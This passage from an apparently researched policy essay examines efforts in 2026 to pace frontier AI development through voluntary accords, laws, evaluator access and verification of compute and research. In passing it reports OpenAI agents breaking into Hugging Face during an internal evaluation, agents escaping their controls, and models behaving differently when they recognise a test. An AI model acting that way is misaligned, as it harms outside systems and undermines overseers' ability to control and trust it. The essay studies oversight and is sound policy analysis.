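The Axios report is decent evidence of pressure to shorten testing, but weak evidence of how much testing time the industry has lost. Axios did not say which companies had shortened their tests or by how much on average. The rising cost of compute also makes large tests harder to run. Testers have an interest in asking for more access, although those who need a developer's goodwill have reason to complain less than they might.

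Longer testing before release might also miss the main danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation, before customers could use the most capable model involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, argued after the attack that a badly behaved model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, a rule that only set a minimum testing period before release would apply too late.

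### From a letter to a White House accord

In 2026, people inside the companies began to ask openly for limits that would apply to everyone. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* called for the tools that would make a slowdown possible, though not for a slowdown itself, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The signatories agreed on little beyond that. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.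 The letter committed no company to anything, so there was no commitment for competition to weaken. The US and Chinese governments have since agreed to hold talks on AI, but the tools that the signatories called for do not yet exist.

On 12 September, Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently by themselves, he had thought a slowdown made little sense. Business Standard reports that he now considered the situation "totally different", partly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

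Amodei proposed three steps, each covering more competitors than the last:

- Each company would admit independent evaluators and give them about as much access as its own employees have.
- American companies would adopt common standards, so that none could gain by undercutting the others on safety.
- Governments would reach international agreements, which might eventually include a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

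His rivals replied within days. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and recalled his own suggestion that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind connected the essay to his proposal for an industry body that would test models and could coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

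None of these replies included a promise to develop AI more slowly while others carried on. The only step companies took immediately was to promise evaluators access, which mainly requires them to give up some secrecy and staff time. This is roughly what the models of competition predict.

A broader agreement followed on 29 September, when the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord commits the companies to four layers of oversight, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, and to set up an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will also check the controls, and an independent board committee will receive the results and make sure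 the company fixes any problems.

The Accord names no common auditor and no standard way to test a model, so each company can choose its own. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories accepted that governments might later write its measures into law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

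Gan applies his model to the Accord and points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Better controls could make development safer, but a developer would gain as much from speeding up as before. In his baseline, if every developer raised the share of compute it uses for safety research from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the probability of catastrophe would still be about 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%. On those assumptions, every developer could comply fully with an agreement on safety controls, and most of the danger from racing would remain.

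The Accord may not last long, given what happened to another voluntary agreement. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies launched the AI Elections Accord, a pledge to limit the use of AI to mislead voters. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that many of them published progress reports, but that the pledge expired at the end of 2024 and was not replaced at the next conference.

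### Whether the promises of September 2026 led to anything

The government has followed up on the Accord, though slowly. On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. He also told it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Force therefore has to oversee the companies' safety promises while protecting their lead over China. Clayton told CNBC after the Force's first meeting that it had agreed on a way to make sure companies carried out the Accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

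A meeting with the six signatories on 3 December 2026 produced the first deadlines, according to a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee "will aim" to have met. Most of the Accord was therefore still a plan in early December, but the companies had accepted deadlines that outsiders can check.

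Companies have appointed evaluators more quickly, but on narrower terms than Altman promised. Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should serve as its evaluator.

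METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can remove narrowly defined details, but METR can publicly object when it does. Other evaluators have less freedom at first, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

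OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers these evaluators good choices but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen access over time.

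ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz points out that the company did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise. If OpenAI now measures itself against the Accord, the weaker collective agreement may have let it avoid keeping the stronger individual promise.

Competition seems to have restricted what evaluators could see and publish more than it discouraged companies from admitting them. Anthropic's pledge put pressure on OpenAI to match it, which helped the practice spread. But Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible in its negotiations.

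### Binding rules

The European Union's AI Act shows how competition can affect a law before it passes. In 2022, France proposed extending the planned Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for those models. The three governments argued for self-regulation so that European companies could compete.

Kraus attributes France's reversal to events in between. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the French company Mistral had raised €105 million to build its own models. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance became too expensive.

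The three governments did not prevail. The Act became law in 2024 and has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, examine a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

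Other European rules fared worse. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the Act's rollout. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). So enacted laws can be weakened too. However, the delay affected rules on how AI is used, where competitive pressure should be weaker.

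In the United States, binding rules have come from the states. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers will have to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53, a California law that mainly requires developers to disclose their safety practices.

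Opponents in Congress tried to remove such state laws through a moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters often argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back in the race with China. But they could not find even 50 votes in the Senate, as Transformer's *A deal not worth making* noted in October 2025. A second attempt failed two months later, when Congress left the measure out of its annual defence bill.

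States can also act through the courts, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. If the state wins, moving too fast could bring OpenAI costs that no voluntary agreement would have imposed.

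### What has lasted so far

One reading of this record is that companies and governments weaken or drop commitments as soon as those commitments threaten their position. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, citing the conduct of other developers. France changed its position on regulation once it had a company to protect, and New York dropped its ban on unsafe releases. Altman's promise to evaluators narrowed within two months.

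The other reading is that governments imposed binding duties on frontier developers while they were competing, despite strong opposition. The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models over the objections of its largest members. New York passed a weaker law than its legislature wanted, and Congress refused to override it.

Each reading is right about a different kind of rule. The duties that lasted mostly require a developer to test, publish, report or give outsiders access. This work takes staff time and may reveal secrets, but a company can usually do it while training its next model. The commitments that disappeared would have made a company stop training or hold back a release. Legal force also mattered, because a company could drop its own pause pledge by revising a document, while opponents of state laws needed a majority in Congress and did not get one.

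The EU is the main exception, because the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model. But it has had that power for only about four months. The real test would be whether the Commission would use it against a leading model while a rival's stayed on sale, perhaps with Washington threatening to retaliate.

These cases are too few to support firm conclusions. Legislators often choose disclosure rules because they are easier to pass, so these rules have survived partly because they demanded little. Companies can also still pause training after written promises to do so are dropped. OpenAI halted some of its training several times in 2026 after its agents escaped their controls, although no law required it to. However, it has not had to maintain a pause while a rival used the time to overtake it permanently.

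## What can be verified about a developer's work, and how

A promise to slow down does little to reassure a rival that cannot check it. How well anyone can check depends on what exactly the developer has promised. An agreement or law on frontier development might need answers to six questions:

- How much compute does a developer or country have, and where is it?
- What are the chips doing?
- Is a large training run under way?
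- What research is the developer carrying out?
- What can its models do?
- Is it hiding anything?

Governments or developers already use some methods of verifying AI developers' work. Researchers have demonstrated others in prototypes, and the rest are only proposals. Nearly all of these methods reveal some information to outsiders, so a developer may resist even a check that it would pass.

### Whether there is anything to inspect

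Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that any of these checks could limit AI development worldwide. Koonin, a former under-secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, first describes how nuclear weapons programs can be detected. A country that wants a bomb has to build large plants to produce enriched uranium or plutonium. Satellites can detect the plants, and instruments can detect explosions and traces in the air. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can therefore inspect sites and count materials, although Iraq, North Korea and Libya evaded it for a time.

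Biological weapons are harder to detect, but someone making a pathogen may have to order DNA from a company that can screen the order. Koonin thinks inspectors have no comparable check on AI development, because a developer can rent ordinary chips, use published methods and copy the finished weights in seconds. He argues that training a language model on rented chips looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather.

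He accepts that a government can make developers on its territory keep detailed records and show them to officials. He also supports narrow international agreements, for example on AI systems designed to develop biological weapons. But he rejects the idea that such measures could restrain development everywhere.

Compute is a physical bottleneck for frontier AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that compute suits verification because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have much of it. Peter Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A few factories make nearly all the best chips, and a few suppliers provide the memory and machinery they need. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

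Koonin and Barnett are partly talking about different things. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. An agreement to stop everyone from training models of that size would probably fail for the reasons he gives, but if an agreement covered only frontier training runs, inspectors could visit the very large buildings where those runs take place. His comparison with weather forecasting also assumes that the observer is outside the data centre. An inspector inside it, or the company that rents out the chips, can see much more.

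### How much compute there is, and where

The paperwork from American export controls is the nearest thing to a register of AI chips. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. As ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains, a supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. (The H100, an Nvidia chip, is a common unit of AI compute.) Data centres must answer questions about who their customers are, and the department treats those that don't answer as possible violators.

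Here the supplier and the data centre make the declarations, and officials check them. Much depends on how thorough those checks are, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. Outside estimates are also uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that China rented more than a third of its compute abroad. In November, using a new model, it put the share at about a fifth.

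*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares several ways to check whether a chip stayed where the buyer said it would, which paperwork cannot show. Inspectors can already look around a data centre by video, though this is fairly intrusive to set up. They could also ask a buyer to return particular chips at short notice, which a buyer who had smuggled them elsewhere would struggle to do.

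A less intrusive proposal checks a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be far away or just have a poor connection. The US Chip Security Act would require some means of tracking exported chips. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, a House committee passed the bill in 2026, and a version of it went into the Senate's annual defence bill.

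Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Smuggled chips leave few records, and governments may refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres. A register would therefore give only a minimum figure for a country's compute.

### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are running. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that rules on development can be verified. One of its examples is the claim that certain compute is "only being used for inference and not training". Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer customers.

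Training and inference tend to produce different patterns in a chip's power and memory use. Software can look for these patterns, much as cloud companies already look for customers who secretly mine cryptocurrency. Barnett describes the existing tools as prototypes and demonstrations, and he thinks they would have to withstand attacks by states before rival countries could rely on them.

Researchers have not settled on one approach. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight earlier proposals, of which five include tamper-proof cameras and four include monitoring devices on the chips. However, rival countries may not trust the same chip, because whoever made it could have built in a way to cheat. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would hold a fingerprint,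 a short code computed from the data, for everything that crossed the link, so they would notice if the owner later showed them an altered version. But this covers only what goes in and out, so inspectors would still have to work out what happened inside.

Even an accurate report of how much computing went to training and how much to inference might not reveal a violation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such totals are not enough to show whether a country is following detailed rules, and that inspectors need evidence about individual jobs. This need is more pressing with modern training, because in reinforcement learning a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, and the attempts are inference. A developer could therefore truthfully report a lot of inference while improving its next model.

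Barnett notes that if no monitoring method proved trustworthy, countries could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would be very convincing, but the chips would earn nothing while they were off.

### Audited disclosure of compute use

Within a company, the records could be far more detailed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that every developer regularly publish how it divides its compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. The AI Futures Project published the three-step proposal in November.

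The company first logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used, the person responsible, the model and data involved, and whether the results feed into training. It then converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs, using both AI and human reviewers, according to whether they contribute to research on capabilities. Finally, it publishes the totals. Larsen and Dean give an invented example of such a disclosure, and show how it might look after the company had moved compute away from research:

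| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The research share, which combines the rows for capabilities research and for customer traffic that feeds training, falls from 66% to 20%. Larsen and Dean suggest a stricter cap of 15%. They roughly estimate that starting such a cap in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

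Sorting the jobs is the weakest part. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, but admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such ambiguities create loopholes in laws that already depend on compute thresholds. They propose seven principles for accounting standards that would be harder to game and that companies could apply consistently across countries.

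Audited disclosure is still a proposal, though it needs no new hardware. Developers presumably keep some record of who uses their chips, because compute is one of their largest expenses.

### What research a developer carries out

A cap on compute limits the amount of research but not its content. An agreement to halt progress might also have to ban certain kinds of research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce such a ban. Scher and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and start from the same draft agreement to halt AI development. So they want verification to work, but both describe its weaknesses plainly.

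For known developers, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system would read the company's research code and tell inspectors only whether it had found something forbidden, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would have to make sure that the company ran the check every time and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer. They could also station people in the company permanently, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

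Research is much easier to hide than training. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips. He knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want to test its ideas at scale. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs on large, monitored clusters and look for methods that nobody has published or declared. A secret group might still make discoveries, but using them on those clusters would carry a serious risk of exposure.

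For now, inspectors could also monitor the people who do the research. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, though with a very wide range. If AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and interviews with scientists will reveal much less.

### What a model can do

Developers and outside evaluators already test models for dangerous abilities. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, that is strong evidence it has the ability. Epoch AI's researchers, for example, got GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox. A failure would have shown only that the model failed with those instructions, tools and time limits. Someone else might have succeeded with better instructions or a little extra training.

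A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the company's earlier work with OpenAI showed how a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. Scher writes that, for reasons like these, nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

A rule that no model may have a certain ability is therefore impossible to verify fully. An outside party can much more easily verify that a developer ran certain tests and stopped if the model passed them. Scher also suggests using tests to detect violations of an agreement to limit compute and research. A sudden improvement in developers' models would suggest that someone was breaking the agreement. This would justify an investigation but not prove a violation, because researchers cannot accurately predict how much a model should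 improve. Evaluators also cannot test models they don't know about.

### What evaluators inside a company can see

Evaluators who work inside a company can examine how it trained a model and what happened during training. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives some idea of what this adds. It reviews the claims about the risks of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Those claims relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Outsiders cannot repeat such a review, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

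Outside assessors may see only part of a developer's work, as METR's terms at OpenAI show. METR's first assessment there covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, METR can sample model versions saved during training and read records of misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors caught. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out.

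Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out even narrower terms. From early December, Transluce's staff have access for six weeks to a handful of models, some of OpenAI's internal tests and a large number of transcripts. They can read the models' raw reasoning, which is the text a model produces while working on a problem. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

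Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal evaluation. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will at least receive the full report.

An unusual rule in Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets evaluators publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that merely make the company look bad.

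Giving outside investigators access doesn't guarantee that they will understand what they examine. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

These arrangements would not verify a limit on research, either. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they are meant to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. An evaluator looking for deceptive behaviour may never need to see how the company divides its compute.

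### Whether anything is hidden

All the methods so far work best on chips and companies that inspectors already know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Inspectors cannot monitor a site they have not found, and a relatively small site could be enough to run experiments or AI systems that do research.

He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work will be the most effective ways to find such projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects from their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, or asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which that state cannot refuse. No member has ever used this power, which suggests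 that such a right is difficult to exercise.

The search will probably get harder. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three to 60 each year. Suppose a model now takes 100,000 chips to train. Eight chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after a little under nine years at the slowest of these rates, or a little over two years at the fastest. This extrapolation probably exaggerates the danger, because some of the most important improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

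Other trends are also making verification harder. Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more places, and researchers are getting better at training one model across many small sites. Once a dangerous model exists, a few chips may be enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

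Koonin's argument therefore describes frontier training poorly today but could describe it well within a decade. Barnett, unlike Koonin, sees this prospect as a reason for governments to start tracking chips and developing monitoring now, while there are still few places to watch, because nobody will know in advance when it will be too late.

### How ready the methods are, and what they give away

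The table grades the main methods by readiness and gives the most important thing that a competitor might learn if the information leaked.

| Method | Readiness | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences and customer checks | In use | Who is buying or renting chips, and how many |
| Video inspection of data centres | In use for export checks | The layout and equipment of the site |
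| Location checks by signal delay | Proposed, using existing technology | Roughly where the chips are |
| Monitoring of chip activity | Demonstrated in prototypes | When a company is training, and on what scale |
| Audited compute disclosure | Proposed | How a company divides its compute between research and customers |
| Automated review of research code | Proposed, though similar tools already look for bugs | Little, if the software reports only violations |
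| Model evaluations | In use | What an unreleased model can do |
| Evaluators inside the company | In use, mostly as pilots | Training methods, plans and internal failures |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | In use in other fields | Whatever the person chooses to reveal |
| Proof that a developer has deleted a model | No known method | Not applicable |

The verification methods closest to use mostly concern chips and finished models. Methods for checking whether a developer is respecting a limit on research are less mature, and they also involve its most valuable secrets. Anthropic describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive and gives this as one reason for letting evaluators see evidence that it cannot publish. But evaluators may need the same information to judge how dangerous a model is, a person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters in the report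 carried by CNA.

This conflict is hard to avoid with compute disclosure because the published totals are themselves useful to rivals. A company that saw a sharp rise in the share of a competitor's compute going to research might guess that a new model was coming. If every developer published its figures, though, each would learn about as much as it revealed. Disclosure between countries is riskier because a list of data centres could also be used to choose military targets.

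More research could reduce the information each check reveals. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues include better verification technology among seven areas in which the United States should prepare, even though they are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

### Checking a cap on the research share

Suppose a company has the equivalent of one million H100s and has agreed to keep its research share to 15%. It reports 15% but actually uses 25%. In a 30-day month its chips provide 720 million hours of computing, so it has to hide 72 million of them. That is the output of 100,000 chips running day and night. (These numbers are invented.)

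The company could do the extra research on undeclared chips. It would then have to hide that it had bought or rented 100,000 chips, which would cost billions of dollars to buy, and that it was using more than 100 megawatts of electricity. An auditor with access to its accounts, its suppliers' invoices and its power bills would probably notice.

A developer could instead run the extra jobs on its declared chips and leave them out of the log. But the auditor knows how many chip-hours are available each month, so the developer would have to report the missing hours as idle time. If 7% of the compute was idle and the hidden jobs used another 10%, the developer would have to report 17% as idle, and power readings would show that many of the chips reported as idle were running.

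The easiest way to cheat would be to log the jobs but mislabel them. Labelling them as work for customers is risky because the auditor can compare them with payments. Labelling them as safety research is harder to detect, because safety research brings in no payments to compare and many experiments really do serve both purposes.

To catch capabilities research reported as something else, the auditor could pick jobs at random from the 85% of compute that the company reported as other work. Larger jobs would be proportionally more likely to be picked. The auditor would then read the code, examine the data and the resulting model, and question the people who ran the job.

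Ten of those 85 percentage points are mislabelled, so each job the auditor picks has about a 12% chance of being mislabelled. If the auditor recognises every mislabelled job, 20 picks will expose the company 92% of the time. If the auditor recognises only half of them, 20 picks will expose it 70% of the time and 40 picks 91%. If the auditor recognises only one in ten, even 40 picks will expose it just 38% of the time, so the auditor would need far more.

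Random checks of individual jobs are therefore the method most likely to expose this kind of cheating, as long as the auditor understands the research well enough to question how the jobs are labelled. A whistleblower might expose it first, because a scheme of this size would involve many researchers who knew what their experiments were for. One mislabelled job could be an honest mistake, so the auditor would need to find several before accusing the company of breaking its commitment.

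Smaller violations are harder to find. If the company exceeded the cap by one percentage point instead of ten, even an auditor who recognised every mislabelled job would have only a 38% chance of finding one after 40 picks. But the company would also gain much less from cheating.

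## When rivals can keep an agreement

Detecting a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. Suppose two developers agree to cap their research share at 15%, and one learns a year later that the other never complied. If the violator already has a much better model, the discovery comes too late. Detection also achieves little if the only possible response is to start racing again and the honest developer would lose more from a race than from tolerating the violation.

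An agreement can last only if each side expects to do better with it than without it, can discover cheating in time to respond, and would want to carry out the response it has threatened. Companies in one country can meet these conditions more easily than countries can, because their government can punish a company that cheats. Nobody has comparable power over the United States or China.

### A national rule

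Under a national rule, a company that slows down doesn't have to fear its domestic rivals, because they have to slow down too. If one of them cheats, a regulator can fine it or order it to stop, so the others don't have to punish it by racing. The companies still have to believe that the regulator will act, and they might doubt that if the government also wants its leading developer to stay ahead of China.

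The US government could impose such a rule today with little preparation, argue Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the AI Futures Project. They give four options:

- The government could order a temporary pause in improving models, for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
- It could set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work, so anyone who hid capabilities research there would be giving it to competitors.
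- It could let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- It could limit the risk that each company creates, for instance to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, with independent assessors making the estimate.

Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best option if the government runs it well. But it would take longer to prepare, and an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it more easily because the risk estimates are subjective.

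Larsen and Dean's proposed 15% cap is a simpler version of the minimum shares. In their hypothetical example, it would cut a company's research share from 66% to 15%. They expect the cap to cause a one-year delay. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the time to set up something more durable.

The delay is limited because a company's compute keeps growing. If it doubles every six months, as in Gan's takeoff model, 15% of the company's compute will equal 66% of today's total after about 13 months. If a takeoff would last 18 months at a 66% share, Gan's formula for research progress implies that the cap would extend it by about nine months, to 27 months. This makes Larsen and Dean's estimate plausible but doesn't independently support it, because the 18-month figure also comes from the AI Futures Project.

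The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published the 23 recommendations by Fist, Khan and colleagues, is less sure that anyone should slow AI down. It calls "pacing" vague and points out that slower progress could delay new medicines and economic growth. It notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in capabilities, even though AI was doing more of the research. Fully automating that research might only keep progress on its present trend.

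IFP would therefore make pacing conditional. The government would first set thresholds for the kinds of automated research that are likely to be dangerous. If developers crossed one, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff from that research to spreading existing AI or making further research safer. IFP thinks preparation should start now, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

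It suggests five criteria for measures to adopt in the meantime. They should:

- address only serious and irreversible harms;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- be worth having even if automated research turns out to be harmless;
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

The 15% cap meets some of these criteria well. Customers would get most of the compute it frees, and a national version would bind careless companies as well as careful ones. But it would begin on a fixed date whether or not research had become dangerous, and it would restrict harmless capabilities research too. Audited disclosure of compute use, without a cap, fits the criteria better because the government would learn something useful either way.

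### Why companies can't easily agree among themselves

Companies could try to agree on a pace privately, without government involvement, but this might be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn deals between rivals to limit output without considering whether they had benefits. European Union law expressly prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition by limiting "technical development", and pacing fits that description.

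Safety may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete at cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. That deal harmed the public, whereas pacing is meant to protect it. But the case shows that companies can break the law by holding back a technology even if they never discuss prices.

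European law exempts some agreements that promote technical or economic progress and benefit consumers. The companies would have to prove that theirs qualified, which would be difficult for an agreement to slow progress.

Companies have safer ways to cooperate. American law generally protects them when they jointly ask the government for a rule. Courts also tend to be more lenient about common testing standards, provided each company can still move as fast as it likes. Companies that want to limit speed would be safest if a legislature imposed the limit or exempted their agreement from antitrust law.

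Legislation would also make the limit more credible. Courts will not enforce an illegal agreement, so if one company broke a private deal, a company that had kept to it could respond only by speeding up again. Critics who call pacing a cartel are also partly right, because established developers could use a private limit to protect their position. A regulator could set the limit independently of their interests.

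### Two governments and a shrinking window

Two governments have no regulator above them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that both pause capabilities research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Both have a lot to gain from this. In the baseline scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if they race, 27% if they pause for 12 months, and 2.3% if they pause for all 36. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff. If it continues until both have done so, a 24-month pause only reduces the probability from 99% to 79%.

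The follower in Gan's model starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it helps a great deal while the gap is wide and hardly at all near the end. If the leader halts and the follower keeps going, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In a simplified version where the follower's own research proceeds at a steady speed, the catch-up time is

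T = ln(1 + u)/δ

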